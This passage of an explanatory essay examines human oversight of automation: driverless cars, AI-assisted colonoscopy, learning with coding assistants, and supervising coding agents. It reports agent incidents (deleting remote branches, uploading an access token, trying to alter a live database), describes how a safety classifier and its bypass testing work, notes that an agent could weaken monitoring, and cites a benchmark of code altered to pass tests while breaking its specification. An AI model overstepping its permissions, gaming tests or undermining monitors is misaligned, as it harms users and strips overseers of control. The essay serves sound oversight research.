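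Nobody outside the companies knows how much their safety records depend on remote help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Several said their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach a worker in time. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies much less to Level 4 than to Level 2 or 3, because a slow human response usually causes a delay rather than a crash. The protection is weaker on a freeway, where stopping can be dangerous. Removing the driver spares the person in the car most of the problem Bainbridge described, but test drivers and remote staff still face a smaller version of it.

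### Colonoscopy and the skill of looking

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called polyps. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so nobody has to take over suddenly. But the software does part of the visual search, which raises the question of whether doctors search less well without it.

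In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6.0 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the drop is quite uncertain.

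AI may not have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that general trends over time, seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate. The study only compared rates before and after AI was introduced. A comparison group of doctors without access to AI during the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

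Detection rates depend heavily on the mix of patients. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report on a trial at three Norwegian clinics. In its first two phases, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those examined because of symptoms. At similar rates, patients with symptoms would have to replace surveillance patients in about 22 percent of all procedures to lower the overall rate by six points, which would be a big change in a few months. The Polish drop also persisted after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no change). A different mix of patients therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the drop, but no adjustment can account for factors that nobody recorded,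 such as a more hurried schedule.

Pedersen and colleagues' own trial found no deskilling. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
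| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection after AI compared with before was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That range is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. Individually, three experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

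The two studies measured different things, so they do not flatly contradict each other. The Polish measure includes small adenomas and the Norwegian one does not, so doctors could have begun to miss small growths without affecting the Norwegian figures. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in other procedures when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

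If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened in Poland. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, but long enough to pick up a habit of waiting for the software to mark the screen. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used the software. A doctor who kept that habit in unassisted procedures would miss more. This would be closer to automation complacency than to lost ability, and probably easier to reverse, but neither trial tracked the doctors' eyes to find out.

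Any loss has to be weighed against what the software adds when it is on. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher adenoma detection with AI, especially of very small polyps. Nobody has yet shown that finding these prevents deaths from cancer. Doctors using AI also removed 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, a type whose removal may bring cost and anxiety without preventing cancer. Like the Norwegian trial, some other studies of everyday practice have found no gain for experienced doctors.

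Suppose AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate by 5 percentage points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. The clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall only if it uses the AI in more than about 55 percent of procedures (6 divided by 11). A clinic that always uses it would lose nothing until the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it. But if experienced doctors gain nothing from the software in everyday practice, even a small loss would leave them worse off.

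Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, since they benefited most. Bainbridge would have worried about this group too, because they may come to depend on the machine before they have fully learned to search for themselves. The Norwegian trial offers only limited reassurance. Its inexperienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and three of the seven did no more than 25 in the final phase. They also gained well over a year of experience between the first phase and the last. Their raw detection rate rose, but the rise largely disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures (odds ratio 1.03, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.34). They may already have reached their plateau, or the AI may have held back some of the improvement expected from practice. Distinguishing between these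 explanations would require a comparison group of trainees who learned over the same period without AI.

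## Programmers overseeing AI coding agents

Many programmers now give work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions on their own, such as editing files and running commands. Supervising the code an agent writes takes much the same knowledge as writing it. Experienced programmers gained that knowledge before agents existed, as Bainbridge's former manual operators gained theirs before their plants were automated, but beginners have to gain it while using AI. A trial with programmers included a comparison group that learned without AI, which the Norwegian colonoscopy trial lacked.

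### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts behind Trio, skills that a person checking AI-written code would need.

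The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz. The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 percent. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant, and that difference could easily be chance.

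The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio makes one part of a program wait for another, which the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned from working through their errors. This fits Bainbridge's view that knowledge develops through use and feedback, but the trial did not vary the number of errors separately, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

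Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
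| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The four who kept asking for fixes were also the slowest, so they may have been struggling anyway.

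Experiments in education give some support to the idea that the type of help an AI gives affects how well people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those given a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 48 percent higher on practice problems, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI, than students who had no AI tutor. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The AI did much of the work in the first trial, whereas people in the second practised the skill themselves. However, the two trials taught very different skills, and neither controlled how people thought while they used the AI.

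Shen and Tamkin's trial supports one half of the deskilling claim, that people fail to acquire a skill when a machine does the work. It does not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the results apply more to experienced programmers learning a new tool than to beginners learning to program. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would last for months. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further than chat assistants do, because agents require even less of the user, but they did not test agents.

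### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent works in a loop. The AI model proposes an action, the surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. When the program asks for permission, it shows the user the proposed command, such as one that deletes a folder, and runs it only if the user approves.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes incidents inside the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to the model taking more initiative than the user wanted.

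Users may see dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not show inattention. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, which avoids the requests altogether.

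Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most of these requests with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action it checks. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those blocks. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

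If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. This is a takeover, and the user may be out of the loop after leaving the agent to work alone. It is less urgent than a driver's takeover because the agent stops and waits for an answer.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to compare the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on a coding project in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic reports.

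| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Adding human review as a second check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If the two made their errors independently, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of those, or about 16. They probably caught fewer because a command that looks harmless to the classifier often looks harmless to a person too.

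Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This drop of 12 percentage points is close to the average of 10 that Teichner found in vigilance experiments, but his observers detected most signals at first. The testers failed to block most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue during the session cannot explain most of their failures. The drop may have another cause too, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

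The students in Thackray and colleagues' study missed almost nothing, but they knew exactly which number to look for, while the testers did not know they were looking for anything. A programmer at work is closer to the testers' position, because dangerous commands take many forms and the request to run one always looks the same.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures in a product announcement, where it also told customers that teams using auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. The testers had little reason to care about a project that wasn't theirs, and people might guard their own databases more carefully. The announcement also includes data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested,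 compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

The classifier's errors suggest where a person could still help. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, which the classifier can only infer. The experiment could hardly measure this advantage, because the testers had no plans of their own for the project.

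Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results suggest that this will help only if reviewers have fewer decisions to make than with routine requests, and more time for each.

### Does supervising wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, users must pursue their own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to recognize when a shortcut is unsafe.

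Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever output sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next version will produce more of it and be harder to supervise.

Their remedies cover both the software and the organisation around it:

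- The software can ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, require explicit checks before consequential actions, and group related changes so that people review them together.
- Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They can also keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval.
- Either can plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

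Regular work without AI resembles the short periods of manual control that Bainbridge proposed. She rejected artificial failures because they would make operators distrust the machine, but that objection is weaker here because the reviewers in Anthropic's experiment trusted the agent too much, and some distrust might improve their work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is also workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. They argue for these remedies but do not test them.

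They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan as it unfolds. The best evidence for adaptation comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it needs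 correcting.

Experienced users could also be interrupting more because they use automatic approval more. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt. Suppose new and experienced users interrupt at the same rate within each mode, and sessions contain similar numbers of turns. The change of mode would then explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21 percent of turns under automatic approval and 1 percent under manual approval. Such a large difference seems unlikely, which gives Anthropic's interpretation some support. But experienced users are also the people who chose to keep using the product, and they may have been more attentive from the start.

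The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of the agent's turns uninterrupted. Most turns may need no correction, so this figure does not show that users miss many problems. To find out whether interrupting is a better way to supervise, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions each group of users stops. The usage study did not measure this.

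Interrupting also works only if the user can undo what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. A sensible approach would be to let people watch and correct the reversible work, and to require a separate check before any irreversible action.

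Human involvement also becomes less common on harder tasks. On the same interface, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. However, Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like Waymo's requests for remote advice, these questions cannot help with mistakes that the system has not detected.

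### When checking is easier than doing

Bainbridge's logical claim, that a person has no sound basis for checking a machine that does the job better, is weakest where an answer is easier to check than to find. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. An AI system may find a proof that no person could have found, but if it writes the proof in a formal language, a much simpler program can verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the stated theorem is the one they wanted, but this is usually far easier than following the proof.

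Most programming has no such checker. Programmers rely on tests, which compare the code's results on chosen inputs with the expected ones and can miss errors in cases they don't cover. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 examples by changing software so that it no longer did what its documentation required but still passed all its existing tests. In one, a program meant to score answers by exact match accepted answers with a similar meaning instead, so its scores would look normal but mean something different. The examples show that tests can miss such errors, but not how often agents make them, because the researchers introduced the errors deliberately.

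Sun and colleagues then asked eight AI models to find the changes, and the models found only some. They also gave the models records of real coding sessions that stopped just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and asked the models to identify the decision and the evidence for it. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with a method that organised the evidence for the model. AI monitors can therefore reduce how much a person has to read, but a person who looks only at what the monitors flag will miss a good deal.

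Relying on automated monitors also raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system fails. An agent that can run commands might weaken the monitoring, and Anthropic's classifier has rules against switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.

Regular testing is a partial answer, and it works better with software than with people, who would become bored or suspicious if tested with thousands of artificial attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted such attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones Anthropic's classifier would miss. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. But such tests cover only the kinds of attack that somebody has thought of, a limit that Bainbridge also saw in simulators.

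### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in recruitment and policing. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside it. Under the Act's Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives it, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

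- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

This is close to the job that Bainbridge described in 1983, and the list contains most of the tasks she thought people would do badly. Knowing about overreliance may not be enough to prevent it, and a stop button is useful only to someone who has noticed a problem. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules set out what overseers must do without establishing whether they realistically can. Still, Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for people to oversee the system "effectively". It sets no minimum detection rate, but a provider could test whether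 oversight is effective by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as the testers and the classifier did.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
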